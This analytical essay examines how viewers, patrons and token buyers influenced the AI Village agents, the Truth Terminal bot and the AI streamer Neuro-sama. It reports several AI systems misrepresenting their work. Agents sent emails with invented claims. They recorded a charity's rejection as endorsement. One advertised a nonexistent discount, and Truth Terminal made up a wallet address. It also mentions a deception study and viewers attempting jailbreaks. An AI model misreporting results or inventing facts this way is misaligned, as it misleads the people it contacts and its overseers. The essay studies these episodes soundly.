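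Claude 3.7 Sonnet posted on Twitter that the agents needed a person to host the event. Larissa Schiavo, who worked with an organization that studies whether AI systems deserve moral consideration, saw the post the day before the event. She had heard of the Village but hadn't known about the event. In *PRIMARY HOPE*, she explains that she was mainly curious, but also wanted there to be an example of people responding kindly to a harmless request from an AI. The agents' notes listed her as their "PRIMARY HOPE", which she found both alarming and flattering.

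About 23 people came on June 18, 2025, and for about an hour the audience helped run the event as well as watch it. Schiavo read the story aloud, and the guests voted at three points on what should happen. When one choice led to a section that made no sense, she reported it in the Village chat, and the agents corrected the slides while everyone waited.

It's less clear that the agents drew the crowd. Schiavo, a volunteer, recognized most of the guests as people she knew, many of them interested in AI safety, although one had flown in from Texas. Her friends may have mattered as much as anything the agents posted. The staff had also ended the search for a venue and supplied someone to film the event. Later, the agents were trying to order cheese pizza for Schiavo without a credit card when a stranger from a running club offered the group his club's leftover pizza. A viewer following the chat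 could easily have concluded that the agents had ordered it.

A year later, AI Digest gave newer agents a similar goal, with $1,000, a paid venue and Schiavo's help for a week. More than 70 people signed up, and AI Digest's *Organise an event!* (2026) reports that 15 came. The lower attendance isn't good evidence that closing the chat hurt recruitment, because the agents had five days to prepare instead of a month and the event was no longer the first of its kind. Still, money, better models and an experienced organizer weren't enough to bring a bigger crowd.

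### Moderation and a list of whom to trust

AI Digest had been moderating the chat since the first fundraiser, so by the time of the squirrel campaign the agents were responding to messages it had already filtered. Trolls still got through, perhaps because a message about the price of squirrel merchandise isn't offensive and breaks no obvious rule.

Binksmith told The Cognitive Revolution that Claude Opus 4 had also started keeping its own running log in memory of which people in the chat were helpful and which it should not trust, because some came to distract or jailbreak the agents. The agents were almost never dismissive toward anyone in the chat, so a troll would not have known about the log.

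Opus joined the Village on May 23, so it developed the habit within a few weeks. But Binksmith doesn't say whether it ignored the people on the list. It adopted the villain persona at a viewer's suggestion, which shows that it was still easy to influence. In Binksmith's experience, most chat messages came from people who stuck around and wanted to help, so an agent that learned to distrust viewers in general would have lost more than it gained.

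### When did the chat close?

AI Digest's accounts give different dates for when viewers could message the agents. Binksmith writes in a June 2026 FAQ that all viewers could do so from April to August 2025. Tekofsky writes in a review of 2025 that the chat closed to them midway through the merchandise contest, which ran from June 26 to July 15. In a July 16 message announcing the contest results and giving the agents a holiday, Binksmith told them that the chat had "re-opened" (AI Digest, *Holiday*, 2025), which explains most of the difference.

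The first closure must therefore have come between June 30, when paleink solved the problem with the store name, and July 16, probably in the first days of July. The editors of Gemini's post say that Opus began its villain routine only after Gemini had a store, 13 days before the contest ended. If the timeline is right that a viewer's suggestion in the chat set off the routine, viewers could still message the agents at about that time.

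The chat may have opened again for the next holiday, from August 13 to 15. AI Digest says the agents failed for two days to share a working link to a form until "a human" found it, though this could have been a member of staff. Most likely, AI Digest closed the chat while the agents were working on goals from early July, reopened it for holidays, and closed it for good in August. The review would then give the date of the first closure and the FAQ the date of the last. This account could be checked against the changelog in the project's public dataset, which dates changes to the harness.

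The editors of Gemini's post say the July closure was meant to show which strategies the agents would adopt, and how well they would carry them out, without advice from people in the chat. This fits better than the reason Binksmith gives in the FAQ, that the first agents needed guidance and more capable ones could soon act independently. Greater capability can't fully explain the July closure, because the same four models were in the Village before and after it.

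### The same agents with and without viewers

The merchandise contest and the holiday after it were the closest the Village came to testing how viewers affect the agents, because the same agents ran the same stores with the chat open to viewers, then closed, then open again.

After the closure, the agents still made the kinds of mistakes that viewers had been pointing out. Claude 3.7 Sonnet sent marketing emails to an invented domain. Opus published more than 25 promotional articles, some of them advertising a "mystery discount" of 38.5%, until o3 went through the store's checkout and found no discount. Gemini concluded that bugs had trapped it, and on July 9 it published an online article asking for help. The staff had already answered an earlier email from Gemini, which ignored the reply. With viewers no longer able to message the agents, the staff had to step in. The next day, Zak worked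 out that Gemini was clicking in the wrong places, and the staff restarted its computer.

Within about 20 minutes of the chat reopening on July 16, viewers told the agents that most of their T-shirts came in only one size, which the agents hadn't noticed. One viewer had bought an extra-small shirt, the only size available, and it was too small to wear. A day later, paleink explained to Gemini that a "Continue" button wasn't responding because Gemini had priced the shirt below what it cost to make.

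This is fairly good evidence that closing the chat cut the agents off from information they could have used. It's harder to say how much that hurt their sales. The four stores took 44 orders and made $255 in profit, but there's no way to tell how many customers gave up because they couldn't find their size. Other things changed too. In early July, AI Digest clarified that the agents were competing individually and had no money for advertising, and when it reopened the chat, it told the agents they didn't have to follow anyone's suggestions.

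The contest also shows that labeling a result "with chat closed" can be misleading. Tekofsky's review lists the merchandise sales among the agents' achievements after viewers had left the chat, but almost half of the profit came from Opus, whose store had opened thanks to a viewer's hint.

### Why did the second fundraiser raise less?

The two fundraisers can also be compared more broadly. In the second, AI Digest wanted to see how the latest models would do with full autonomy, and planned to run them for about as many hours as in the first.

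| | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Raised | $1,984 | $510 |
| Charity | Helen Keller International and the Malaria Consortium | Doctors Without Borders |
| Viewers in the chat | Yes | No |
| Agents | Claude 3.7 Sonnet throughout, with three others that AI Digest replaced along the way | Newer models, including Claude Sonnet 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 |
| Running time | 60 to 66 hours | Similar, by design |
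| Twitter followers | Hundreds, for Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Barely ten, for GPT-5.4 |
| Promotion aimed mostly at | People | Other AI agents |
| Rules against contacting strangers | Not yet | Yes |

Tekofsky's explanation is that viewers, the main source of donations in 2025, were less excited to follow along in 2026. She attributes this partly to the closed chat, because viewers could no longer chime in, poke the agents or help them. She also thinks an AI fundraiser was less novel now that people were using agents at work.

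A closed chat could reduce donations because the agents no longer receive advice, or because viewers enjoy watching less, and so give less, when they can't take part. The lack of advice doesn't seem to have made the agents less productive. In 2026, they built several websites, a promotional video and a quiz, which was more than their predecessors had managed. So if closing the chat did reduce donations, it probably did so more through its effect on viewers. That would fit Binksmith's impression from 2025 that people helped the agents because they found them endearing and wanted to step in when they saw them struggle. It would also mean that more capable agents, which struggle less, give viewers less reason to help.

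But closing the chat may not drive supporters away. Viewers still bought merchandise in July 2025, though the chat had only just closed and buyers got something in return, such as a T-shirt. That autumn, a newsletter by Claude Opus 4.5 gained 98 subscribers in a week, so an audience was still willing to respond to the agents months after it could no longer message them in the chat.

The agents' choice of whom to address is at least as good an explanation. They had spent the week before the 2026 fundraiser talking to agents outside the Village and continued during it, so most of their promotion went to other AIs, on sites where few readers could have had money to give. Claude Opus wrote 187,270 of the 187,460 comments on one small blogging site for agents. An account called claude sonnet 4 6 bot posted an appeal with a donation link on a version of the Effective Altruism Forum for bots.

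The agents were also under rules that hadn't existed in 2025. Kozobarich, an outside observer of the Village, reports that they weren't allowed to contact people who hadn't written to them first and were hesitant to create social media accounts. They worried that nobody would trust a campaign run by AI, and put more effort into public receipts and ways to check the donation link than into reaching possible donors. The limits on contacting strangers would have made any loss of viewers more damaging, because the agents had to rely on the audience they already had.

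The difference in followers may also come partly from the change of models. Claude 3.7 Sonnet ran the Twitter account that did well in 2025, with a series of jokes about mosquito executives panicking over malaria prevention. GPT-5.4 struggled to gain followers in 2026, and Tekofsky thinks that OpenAI's models are generally worse at social media than the Sonnet models.

The choice of charity could have helped or hurt fundraising. Doctors Without Borders is well known, but the 2025 agents had chosen Helen Keller International using estimates from GiveWell, a charity evaluator popular among effective altruists. They had also advertised on the Effective Altruism Forum, and some of the Village's followers probably cared about GiveWell's estimates.

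The loss of novelty, the outreach rules and the appeals to other AIs would all have lowered donations, just as the closed chat might have. Two totals can't show how much each contributed, and with sums this small, a few generous people could account for most of the gap. Tekofsky compares the project to anthropology rather than a laboratory experiment, and points out that nobody can hold the first AI fundraiser twice. Her explanation is plausible, but the difference between the two totals doesn't establish that keeping the chat open would have brought in more money.

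### What viewers could still do, and what agents no longer could

After the chat closed, viewers still had other ways to reach the agents. They could email them, although Binksmith says today's agents often don't read or act on what arrives. They could suggest goals on Discord or Twitter to the staff, who decide what to pass on. They could also take part in the agents' projects. In September 2025, 39 people completed an experiment the agents had designed to study trust in AI. The agents had aimed for 126 participants, and they accidentally left out the conditions they meant to compare.

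In June 2026, Claude Opus 4.6 set up a guestbook using tools AI Digest had given the agents for making websites that could store what visitors wrote. One anonymous visitor wrote "wow, a bird". On the night of the 2026 event, someone in Europe left greetings for the agents, and Opus replied in under two minutes. The agents also received spam on another page they had made for guests, and hid it themselves. The guestbook let a few visitors exchange messages with the agents again after the chat had closed, this time on a page run by an agent.

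The rules for messages sent by the agents became stricter. In late 2025, while promoting a tool for finding welfare benefits and a puzzle game, Claude agents tried to send about 300 emails. Most went to addresses that didn't exist, but dozens arrived, and the majority contained invented claims. Kozobarich traces one of these claims to an outsider's reply, which changed the agents' later messages only because they misrepresented it to themselves. The charity Heifer International had sent a polite rejection, probably an automatic one, and the agents recorded it in memory as evidence that their tool was useful. By the end of the campaign, they were telling people that Heifer's teams were using the tool to check more than 100 million possible recipients.

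That December, AI Digest asked the agents to perform acts of kindness, and they sent strangers thank-you notes that some recipients considered spam. In one note, which the programmer Simon Willison reproduced on his blog, Claude Opus 4.5 thanked a co-inventor of the text encoding UTF-8 for his life's work. In response, AI Digest told the agents not to send unsolicited messages.

Under the current rule, an agent must submit the recipient and the text to AI Digest for approval before it contacts a real person or posts on a website meant for humans. AI Digest approves the request only if the message would be of substantial value to the person receiving it. Agents don't need approval to answer people who write to them first or to contact AIs outside the Village.

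The exemption for AIs may have had the side effect of making other agents the easier audience, since an agent can get a response from them without waiting for approval. AI Digest seems to have noticed this problem. When it asked the agents to make YouTube videos in 2026, it specified that the target audience was humans, not agents.

### The public record

Researchers can now study the whole history in AI Digest's *AI Village dataset*, which contains about 123,000 chat messages from agents and humans, each with its speaker and time. A separate log of about 233,000 events marks which messages came from humans. The dataset also includes about 165,000 entries that the agents wrote to their memories and more than a million individual steps they took on their computers, most with a screenshot. AI Digest reviews each request for access and forbids users from training models on the data without permission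 or trying to identify the people in it.

With these records, a researcher could trace a viewer's message from the chat to an agent's next actions and see whether it reached the agent's memory. They could also measure how often agents did what viewers asked, how long they took to return to their goal, and how many suggestions were still in their notes a week later. Nobody seems to have published such an analysis. AI Digest's largest study of its own records searched 109,000 summaries of the agents' reasoning for deception, and found 64 cases in which an agent stated an intention to make something up and then did so. The questions Binksmith proposes to outside researchers are mostly about the agents, such as which of them exaggerate their success most.

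Measuring the viewers' influence first requires separating them from the staff, since both are human speakers in the chat and their names don't always show which group they belong to. In the summary of the July holiday, somebody called Zaki coaches Opus through fixing its prices, while Zak, which is also the name of AI Digest's developer, helps o3 look for a button. They may be the same person. The dataset also leaves out viewers' accounts and the exact prompts that the models received, although AI Digest may release the prompts to researchers it has vetted. Even a count of viewers' requests and agents' responses would not show what an agent would have done without a message. Finding that out would require rerunning the same moment with the message removed.

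## How did followers, patrons and token buyers shape Truth Terminal?

Truth Terminal's followers brought it money, publicity and a cryptocurrency, but they don't seem to have given it the obsession that made it famous. The obsession was already in the data that its operator, Andy Ayrey, had used to train the model. Once strangers stood to profit from what it posted, they flooded the account with messages and gifts, and Ayrey had to change what reached the model and who controlled its money. The evidence is harder to interpret than the evidence from the AI Village because the public can't see the posts Ayrey held back.

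### From the Infinite Backrooms to an X account

In March 2024, Ayrey, a designer and AI researcher from New Zealand, set up an endless conversation between two copies of Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus and published it on a website, Infinite Backrooms. According to Blake Dodge's 2025 profile in Pirate Wires, Ayrey had primed one copy with talk of self-awareness and consciousness, while the other simulated a computer. *Truth Terminal*, a reconstruction of events on the forum LessWrong, says he fine-tuned Claude for this, but a commenter there corrects it, saying that he used long, strange prompts and did not change the model's weights.

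Ayrey told Pirate Wires that in about a third of some 9,000 conversations, the Claude models converged on ideas from Hinduism, Taoism and Buddhism. In one conversation, they invented a religion based on Goatse, an obscene photograph of a man stretching open his anus that circulated on the early web. Ayrey thought the idea was catchy and picked it out of the thousands of conversations. In April, he published a mock-academic paper about it with Claude as his co-author.

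Ayrey then fine-tuned a 70-billion-parameter version of Llama, Meta's freely available model, to imitate him so that it could keep talking to Claude. According to Pirate Wires, he made a coding mistake that gave far too much weight to exchanges in which he had made Claude refuse, such as by asking for Goatse jokes, and these became most of the training data. The model came out crude and attention-seeking, like Ayrey as a teenager, rather than curious and reflective.

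Accounts of Truth Terminal's training data differ. In Agnew's interview *Andy Ayrey on Truth Terminal, Agentic AI, and Data Commons*, Ayrey says it was perhaps 500 megabytes, while the LessWrong reconstruction describes about 500 of the strangest Backrooms conversations plus the paper. On either account, the data included Goatse before the model had any followers.

### What the model could read and what Ayrey let through

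The X account opened on June 17, 2024. The model posted by typing commands into a simulated computer terminal, and the harness turned them into tweets. The LessWrong reconstruction reproduces some of the terminal's text, including a reminder in capitals that the model sometimes got stuck on one thread of thought and should always return to Twitter. The terminal's text also calls the posting command the model's "best friend". The harness was therefore partly responsible for how readily the account posted.

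The philosopher Seth Lazar (2024) reports in *The Rise and Fall (and Rise Again) of the First AI Agent* that, by Ayrey's account, the model saw a limited stream of other people's posts, including some replies and private messages. Followers could reach the model directly, but their influence was limited because Ayrey chose which posts it would reply to. He also filtered out racism but let through plenty of sexual content.

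It's less clear how much else Ayrey chose. Know Your Meme's *Truth Terminal* quotes him saying in July 2024 that "there's no unsupervised posting yet". In October, Blockworks' *Preaching the Goatse gospel* reported that he was approving the tweets, and argued that calling the resulting token an "AI agent memecoin" was only half true. Ayrey told Agnew that he selected branches of the model's output, generated more text from the promising parts and worked toward something new. Yet the podcast *Truth Terminal* (Horowitz and Andreessen, 2024) introduces the bot as an autonomous chatbot that produces its content independently. Its hosts are two venture capitalists, one of whom had given the bot money.

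Both descriptions can be partly true, since the model wrote the words and Ayrey decided which of them anybody saw. But selection alone can make an account look much more single-minded than the model behind it. Suppose 5% of the model's drafts mention Goatse, and the operator looks at ten drafts before choosing one to post. The chance that at least one of them mentions Goatse is

$$1 - 0.95^{10} \approx 0.40.$$

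An operator who always picked a Goatse draft when there was one could, for example, produce an account that posted about Goatse 40% of the time, even if only 5% of the model's drafts were about it. Nobody outside the project knows the real numbers, or whether Ayrey favored Goatse at all. He might just as well have been trying to get the model to talk about something else.

There is some evidence that Truth Terminal's fixation on Goatse was its own. Ayrey also put it into the Backrooms with the Claude models, and Know Your Meme shows a conversation in which one of them reprimands it for repeatedly bringing up Goatse. Ayrey set up that conversation, but no followers took part in it.

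### The first Goatse posts and Andreessen's $50,000

For its first weeks, the account posted jokes and general musings with no mention of Goatse. On July 8, an X user asked it a question containing the phrase "deep shitposts". About three hours later, the model mentioned Goatse for the first time, in a reply. Know Your Meme dates the first mention to July 7, perhaps because of time zones. From then on, the account presented itself as promoting the "Goatse Singularity".

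The LessWrong reconstruction compares this to a sleeper agent, a model that behaves normally until a trigger sets off a dormant behavior. A simpler explanation fits the evidence just as well. A model whose training data was full of Goatse would probably have brought it up eventually, and a question about crude jokes was a likely occasion. The user may have affected when the model first mentioned Goatse, but there was only one run, so nobody can say how long it would have taken without the question.

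Truth Terminal attracted money almost immediately. Ayrey had posted an image of what the model wrote it would do with $5 million, and the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen reposted it on July 8 with the words "FREE @truth_terminal". In the exchange that followed, the model's replies listed plans that included a film about the Goatse Singularity and a cryptocurrency, and requested funds for a new processor, "AI tunings" and financial security. Andreessen offered a one-time grant of $50,000 in bitcoin, which the model accepted on the condition that it could keep making fart jokes, writing poetry and thinking about Goatse.

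Ayrey stepped in when Andreessen asked for a Bitcoin address. The model made one up, according to *Un meme, una inteligencia artificial millonaria y la nueva religión de internet*, an article on the Argentine news site MDZ. Money sent there would have been lost. Ayrey created a real wallet and corrected the post. International Business Times' *Permissionless Funding* reports that he confirmed the grant had arrived, and that Conor Grogan of the cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase offered to help set up a secure wallet.

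MDZ also reports that the first $1,000 went to Ayrey in return for access to an image generator, after which the account began posting strange pictures. If so, a patron's money changed what the agent could do, though Ayrey had to build the connection. The article isn't a strong source, because it describes the posting as autonomous, which Ayrey had denied that July.

The grant probably brought followers too. Pirate Wires reports that the account gained 8,000 followers in its first week and that Andreessen was among the first few dozen. But it places the launch in July, and the account had been posting since June 17, so the "first week" was probably the week of the grant. Many of the 8,000 may have come because a famous investor was negotiating with a chatbot.

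### How a stranger's coin won an endorsement

A memecoin is a cryptocurrency based on an internet joke, and its price depends mostly on how much excitement its buyers can create. Websites such as pump.fun let anyone make one anonymously. After the grant, people had a reason to promote their coins to Truth Terminal, and Blockworks reports that hundreds did so for months.

The idea of a token didn't come only from them. In July, Know Your Meme's *Billionaire Marc Andreessen Gives An Artificial Intelligence LLM $50,000* noted that the model had repeatedly mentioned a possible token or memecoin related to Goatse, while insisting that money was not its goal. Ayrey had also signaled in August that he intended to do something along these lines, according to Lazar. But the coin that succeeded came from a stranger. The LessWrong reconstruction gives these times for the night of October 10, 2024:

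- **10:11 p.m.** Truth Terminal posts about a new species called Goatseus Maximus.
- **11:17 p.m.** An X user links a newly created token of almost the same name, GOAT for short, to the account.
- **1:16 a.m.** Ayrey asks the model whether it endorses the token and would buy any.
- **1:28 a.m.** The model says that it does.

Truth Terminal supplied the name, a stranger created a token with that name, and Ayrey asked the question that led to the endorsement. Ayrey later denied creating the coin and said that somebody had tagged Truth Terminal, which then decided to promote it, but this account leaves out his question. The model might have endorsed the token anyway, though nobody can tell from the record, and a language model is quite likely to say yes when asked whether it supports a coin named after its favorite subject.

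Lazar's version of events gives bots a larger role. Swarms of bots on X look for popular memes and promote new coins based on them. They were already active around Fi, another AI account with its own coin. After Fi and Truth Terminal had an exchange, a user invited Truth Terminal to post a wallet address to receive some GOAT, and it did. Part of the crowd that made GOAT famous was therefore automated, but nobody has published an estimate of how much.

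Fi's coin never took off, though it too had an AI character and a crowd of eager speculators, so it is hard to credit GOAT's success to those two things alone. Truth Terminal also had a well-known patron, a running joke and perhaps better luck.

### What GOAT was worth

Most of the dramatic figures about Truth Terminal are market capitalizations, meaning a token's latest price multiplied by the number of tokens in existence. They don't measure how much money people have put in or how much holders could get if they all sold.

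| Date | GOAT | Truth Terminal's wallet | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 14, 2024 | Over $150 million | About $300,000 in GOAT | Know Your Meme |
| The week after the endorsement | Just under $300 million | Over $500,000 in cryptocurrency | Blockworks |
| October 20, 2024 | $0.52 a token | About $1 million in GOAT | Lazar |
| October 25, 2024 | About $0.70 a token, after a peak of $0.85 | About $1.35 million in GOAT | Lazar (wallet value calculated from his figures) |

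At the $0.85 peak, GOAT's market capitalization was almost $900 million. It later reached $1.3 billion, according to Pirate Wires. A Reddit user had already called Truth Terminal a millionaire on October 18, perhaps by counting the other tokens in its wallet.

Truth Terminal grew rich because other people bid up the price of the GOAT tokens it had been given, not because it traded well. The number of tokens in its wallet hardly seems to have changed during this period. Lazar puts it at about 1.93 million. There were roughly a billion GOAT tokens in all, so at a market capitalization of $150 million each was worth about 15 cents and the wallet's share about $290,000, which matches the first row.

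Buyers of the GOAT token were paying partly for the idea that an AI was writing Truth Terminal's posts. Lazar reports that the token's price plunged when someone took a spelling mistake in a post as proof that a person was writing them. Ayrey held some GOAT himself, so he had a financial reason to let the account look independent, whether or not this influenced him.

The account may also have moved the prices of other tokens. On October 21, it briefly endorsed one called Russell, which rose 30% within hours. The LessWrong reconstruction treats this as evidence that AI can influence markets. The timing is suggestive, but memecoins often jump without any endorsement, and the reconstruction doesn't compare Russell's rise with its usual swings.

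### The flood of tokens

Scammers and fans later made thousands of memecoins in Truth Terminal's honor. They constantly tagged the account and sent tokens to its wallet, hoping its attention would raise the price. This worked for Fartcoin, which also took its theme from the model's posts and reached a value of $2.4 billion in January 2025. Blockworks' *GOAT is no longer Truth Terminal's largest holding* reports that another memecoin overtook GOAT in the wallet.

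By this point, the model's posts gave speculators a reason to make coins, the coins gave them a reason to write to the model, and some of what they wrote affected its later posts. In the clearest example, Pirate Wires reports that Truth Terminal once tweeted about a token because an account had threatened to throw the model in a bathtub with a microwave. If that explanation is right, a follower's message directly changed the output in a way that served somebody's financial interest. It also means that Ayrey either approved the post or was no longer checking everything.

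Others tried to talk the model into sending them its money. Lazar points out that this was futile, because the model could access its wallet only through Ayrey. A hacker in Australia had more success by breaking into Ayrey's accounts and promoting worthless tokens, then, according to Ayrey, lost the proceeds in online casinos.

Token promoters pushed so hard that Ayrey eventually built a filter that reduced the model's interactions about cryptocurrency. Their pressure changed the agent through its operator, but the result was the opposite of what they wanted, because they lost much of their access to the model.

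### Did Truth Terminal seek attention and money?

Truth Terminal did ask for money, and it had included a cryptocurrency in its plans three months before GOAT existed. *Giving AI Agents Access to Cryptocurrency and Smart Contracts Creates New Vectors* (2025) says the agent received a wallet containing GOAT and raised the value to over $1 million through promotion. This account treats the agent as the main cause and leaves out the stranger, Ayrey's question and everyone who bought the token. *Existential Conversations with Large Language Models* (2024) gives a more accurate account, in which an anonymous user created the coin, Truth Terminal endorsed it, and the memecoin community hyped it to over $500 million in little more than a week.

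Truth Terminal's requests for money are weak evidence that it was pursuing money. Ayrey had accidentally trained the model on the most attention-seeking parts of his writing, so it would have produced attention-seeking posts whether or not anyone responded. Better evidence would be a change in its behavior in response to results, such as dropping subjects that nobody liked and repeating the ones that brought in followers or gifts. To make such changes, the model would have needed information about how its posts performed. The published descriptions of its harness mention posts and messages but not follower counts or token prices.

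Some of Truth Terminal's behavior is hard to explain as money-seeking. People had been pitching it tokens for months, and it could have endorsed them all. When somebody offered it $50,000, it made up an address. In 2025, it repeatedly offered to give Ayrey all its memecoin money. Even this evidence is uncertain, though, because Ayrey selected which of its posts to publish and may have held back endorsements.

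### Did token holders push it further into one theme?

On the other reading, people with a financial stake picked out one theme from the model's output, spread it and fed it back to the model. The first part, that they picked out the theme and spread it, is well supported. Holders of the GOAT token had a reason to tell as many people as possible about a joke that would otherwise have stayed within a small circle of AI enthusiasts. The account had 113,000 followers by late October 2024 and about a quarter of a million in 2025.

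There is much less evidence that token holders made the model more obsessed with Goatse. The account had been posting steadily about Goatse for three months before the token appeared, which is consistent with the training data being the cause. Token holders seem to have added talk about tokens. The posts about GOAT, Russell and the coin promoted under threat all followed from things other people had created.

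A researcher could count the share of Truth Terminal's X posts that mentioned Goatse and the share that mentioned any cryptocurrency, before and after October 10, 2024. If token holders reinforced the original theme, the Goatse share should have risen, and if they mostly distracted the model, only the cryptocurrency share should have. Nobody seems to have published such a count. It would still combine the model's behavior with Ayrey's choices, and separating the two would require the drafts he rejected. His crypto filter would also lower the cryptocurrency share from whenever he introduced it.

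The crowd could also have changed the model's weights if Ayrey had trained it on its own posts or the replies to them. No published account seems to report that he did, but the model's release date raises the possibility. The LessWrong reconstruction names the model as Llama 3.1, which Meta released in late July 2024, more than a month after the account opened. Either the reconstruction has the wrong version or Ayrey fine-tuned a newer model later. If he did, the training data could have included the posts from June and July.

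### Memetic fitness and Ayrey's own tokens

Ayrey explains the episode more through ideas than through the agent or the crowd. "Memetic fitness" was a theme for both him and his model. Lazar describes it as roughly evolutionary fitness for ideas, where a fit idea gets people to repeat it. Ayrey told Agnew he wasn't sure whether the agent was the model, whose humor had persuaded him to act on its behalf, or the ideas themselves, which were compelling enough for people to make coins about them. *Existential Conversations with Large Language Models* calls the episode a vivid illustration of hyperstition, the notion that a fiction can make itself real by getting people to act on it. The model's output had included a promise to keep writing about Goatseus Maximus until it existed.

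Saying that an idea spread because it was fit explains little if the only evidence of its fitness is that it spread. Solana, the network GOAT runs on, has millions of memecoins, and almost all of them fail, including many with good jokes. GOAT's price was also a poor measure of how much people liked the idea, because the coin's owners would have promoted it even if it bored them. Blockworks' *An absurdist AI bot sparked a viral memecoin. Welcome to the future?* quotes Ayrey saying, surely correctly, that the coin "creates an extra incentive to spread a meme far and wide".

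On October 21, 2024, ten days after the endorsement, Ayrey disclosed that he held 1.25 million GOAT, all gifts, and had not traded any. At Lazar's price four days later, they were worth about $875,000. His tokens and Truth Terminal's together made up about 0.3% of the supply. In a statement reproduced by IQ.wiki, he said that trading on his inside knowledge would go against his integrity, and he promised not to change his holdings until there was a transparent way of governing them. He also planned to move the bot's wallets into legal entities such as trusts.

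Andy Ayrey, Truth Terminal's creator, had a conflict of interest even if he sold nothing, because he held GOAT, chose which messages the model answered and could block what it wrote. A rule about trading doesn't address whether he would approve a post that might make the token crash. His disclosure counts in his favor, and nobody has produced evidence that he steered the posts to raise the price.

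### The foundation and the years since

The gifts eventually forced a change in who was responsible for the agent. CryptoRank's *Truth Terminal Foundation Brings Independent AI to Crypto* reports that Ayrey learned from a review that he was legally responsible for the wallet and the intellectual property. In January 2025, he set up a foundation to hold both, which could also hire staff and buy computer chips. ChainCatcher's *Truth Terminal established a foundation and completed off-exchange trading of FARTCOIN* (2025) adds that the foundation was meant to protect the project from outside interference, and that Ayrey and a finance committee had discussed how to manage the wallet. They also sold some Fartcoin privately instead of on an exchange, which would have kept the market from seeing a large sale by the coin's most famous holder.

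Ayrey's stated goal for 2025 was to make Truth Terminal a "sovereign, independent entity", but human custodians sign contracts for the foundation and people manage the money. Ayrey was also still filtering the account that year, and told Pirate Wires that there were things he didn't let it tweet.

Ayrey also found Truth Terminal a different audience. His research lab, Upward Spiral, is developing ways to train models on ideas it considers socially beneficial, and runs a forum where Truth Terminal talks with people interested in AI consciousness, child development and dreams. Pirate Wires describes the model as often "sweet" and generous there. That could be a lasting change, or the model could be responding to kinder messages, as it had responded to threats and token promotions on X. Ayrey hopes that conversations in such spaces can become training data. If he uses them to train Truth Terminal,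 an audience he has chosen will help shape its weights.

Little reliable reporting covers the account in 2026. An MDZ article online that year claims that the AI had earned $66 million but could not spend any of it because the law did not recognize such an owner. That can't be quite right, since the same article describes a $1,000 purchase, and the foundation had sold Fartcoin in January 2025. The $66 million may be a valuation from when memecoin prices were near their peak. The model legally can't own property, though, so people still have to decide what to do with the money its followers gave it.

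## What have studies of AI streamers found about chatting and paying viewers?

Viewers try to steer Neuro-sama, the most popular AI streamer, far more often than they try to steer comparable human streamers, and some believe their reactions have shaped its personality. The two main studies looked at viewers' messages, survey answers and comments, but neither measured how much viewers changed the model's behavior. People who pay Neuro-sama mostly get a better chance of an answer and, unlike Truth Terminal's token buyers, can't hope to make a profit.

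### Vedal, the model and the chat

Neuro-sama began as a program that played the rhythm game *osu!*. Its developer, a British programmer who goes by Vedal, first streamed it in 2019, when it couldn't speak. He says a viewer came up with its name. In December 2022, he relaunched it on Twitch with a language model, a synthetic voice and an animated avatar of a girl. The Daily Dot's *An AI-powered VTuber has become the top Twitch streamer* explains that the model responds to viewers' prompts and questions, and a text-to-speech program turns the response into Neuro-sama's voice. In January 2026, the channel had 296,482 paying subscribers, more than three times as many as the human streamer in second place.

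Viewers can write to the model through free chat messages or paid ones, which the stream highlights and plays aloud. Vedal has declined to explain how the speech model works, and neither study describes how the harness chooses which chat messages the model reads. In the streams that *My Favorite Streamer is an LLM* covers, viewers sent more than seven chat messages a second on average, so the harness must skip most of them.

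Vedal controls the software, the training data and the filters. When a filter catches something, Neuro-sama says "filtered" instead, and Vedal can turn any filter off. He often appears on the stream as a turtle and can talk to the model during a broadcast, then change its code afterward. In his developer streams, he works on the code in front of viewers and takes their suggestions, so the audience can also influence the model through him.

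Vedal himself made the best-documented change to Neuro-sama's persona. In late December 2022, Neuro-sama denied the Holocaust on stream, which Vedal blamed on the model trying to give witty replies to the chat. After clips spread, he improved the filter, began selecting the training data by hand and started moderating the chat. Twitch then banned the channel for two weeks in January 2023. When Neuro-sama returned, a journalist found it less foul-mouthed but still eccentric. Viewers' messages may have led to the remark, and public criticism probably hurried Vedal's changes. He made several at once, so it's unclear which of them cleaned up the language.

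ai_sponge, an AI-generated parody of *SpongeBob SquarePants* from the same period, accepted suggestions from its chat without such controls. Sexual dialogue became common, and the platforms banned the show several times.

### What people pay to write

*My Favorite Streamer is an LLM* combines a survey of 334 fans, interviews with 12 of them, and the chat logs of 22 streams. It uses the logs to compare Neuro-sama with Filian and Camila, two human VTubers (streamers who perform through animated avatars). The researchers chose these two because they also stream in English on Twitch, have audiences of similar size, and mostly chat with viewers.

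| | Neuro-sama | Filian | Camila |
|---|---|---|---|
| Streams | 8 | 6 | 8 |
| Hours | 20.6 | 23.3 | 23.5 |
| Chat messages | 550,628 | 328,645 | 201,511 |
| Paid messages | 838 | 278 | 282 |
| Paid messages per hour | 41 | 12 | 12 |
| Chat messages for each paid one | 657 | 1,182 | 715 |

Neuro-sama received over three times as many paid messages per hour as either human streamer. But its chat was much busier, and Camila's viewers sent almost as many paid messages per chat message.

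The larger difference was in the purpose of the paid messages. The researchers had Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash watch a short video clip from around each message and classify the message as proactive (steering the stream) or reactive (commenting on something the streamer had said or done). Gemini classified 85% of Neuro-sama's paid messages as proactive, and more than half of those sent to the human streamers as reactive. At those rates, Neuro-sama received about 35 paid attempts to steer the stream per hour, compared with an average of fewer than six for each human streamer.

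To check the labels, one of the researchers classified 50 messages and agreed with Gemini on all of them. A classifier that was wrong 5% of the time would still pass this test about 8% of the time ($0.95^{50} \approx 0.08$), but errors of that size couldn't explain the gap between Neuro-sama and the humans.

The inconsistent definition of "proactive" is a bigger problem. In the main text, a message can be proactive even if it's related to what the streamer was just discussing. The instructions to Gemini in the appendix define a proactive message as one that is not directly related to it. They also allow the answers "both" and "unclear", and the study doesn't explain how those answers were sorted into two categories. If Gemini followed the printed instructions, it may not have counted some on-topic requests as proactive. That could exaggerate the difference between the streamers if people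 who write to human streamers are more likely to stay on topic.

The free chat shows a similar pattern. A second model, GPT-4.1-mini, sorted chat messages into six categories. Questions and commands were the largest category in Neuro-sama's chat, at 26%, slightly ahead of general reactions such as "lol". In the humans' chats, general reactions were the most common. The researchers checked 100 messages for each streamer, and agreement between the human and the model was high, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.80 to 0.85. (This statistic corrects for agreement by chance, and 1 is a perfect score.)

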